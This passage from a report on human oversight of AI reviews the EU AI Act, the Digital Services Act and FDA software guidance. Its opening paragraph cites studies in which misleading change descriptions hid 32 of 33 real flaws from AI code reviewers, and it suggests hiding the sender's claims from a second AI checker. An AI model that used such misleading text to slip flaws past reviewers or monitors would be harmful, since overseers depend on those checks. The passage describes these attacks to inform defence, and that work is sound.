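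The false notes came from the researchers, but Liu and Gao also cite deliberate attacks. In one study, misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real flaws from AI reviewers in production systems. In another, misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models, but that study tested only 100 samples. An organisation that adds a second AI should therefore withhold the first one's verdict and, where possible, any text in which the sender vouches for the item. The second AI can then supplement the human check, but a person still has to audit what both systems clear.

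### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it.

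The law requires more than having someone present. Article 26 also requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Making overseers aware of over-reliance is also a weak safeguard, since warnings reduced it in some experiments but not in others.

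Article 14 also does not generally require a person to confirm each verdict. A system that automatically closes items it confidently judges benign could probably comply if staff could monitor and interrupt it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has its own exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

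None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the second includes medical devices. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage. An ordinary company's phishing filter probably belongs to neither group. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

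The EU's Digital Services Act has a narrower rule for online platforms. Under Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, platforms must decide complaints about moderation decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording lets staff supervise the process at a high level without examining every complaint. But the Act's preamble describes complaint systems as "subject to human review where automated means are used" (Hannes Snellman, *Recital DSA 58*), which suggests a closer check.

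On either reading, Article 20(6) requires qualified people to be involved but does not require evidence that they correct mistakes. It also applies only after someone complains, so it does not cover a harmful post that the AI clears and nobody challenges. An adversary whose post the AI rightly removed can use the complaint to try to persuade a person, perhaps with the cited rules and empty links that swayed people in the Dianping experiment.

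In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses human review to help decide which medical software it regulates. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version 29 January 2026), software can fall outside the rules for medical devices if it meets several conditions. One is that a health professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the mammography tools in the earlier experiments would count as devices.

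The FDA recognises that time pressure can make such a review unrealistic. The National Law Review reports that the agency will now consider the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when judging whether a professional can review the basis. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* adds that the guidance warns about automation bias, especially when time is short, and still treats software for time-critical decisions as a medical device. Emergency triage software would therefore probably remain under FDA regulation.

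The FDA's condition requires the software to give a clinician a real opportunity to check its advice, which goes further than requiring her to be present. But the condition applies to the software's design and intended use, so a product could meet it even if most clinicians never looked at the basis for a recommendation, or looked and still accepted wrong recommendations.
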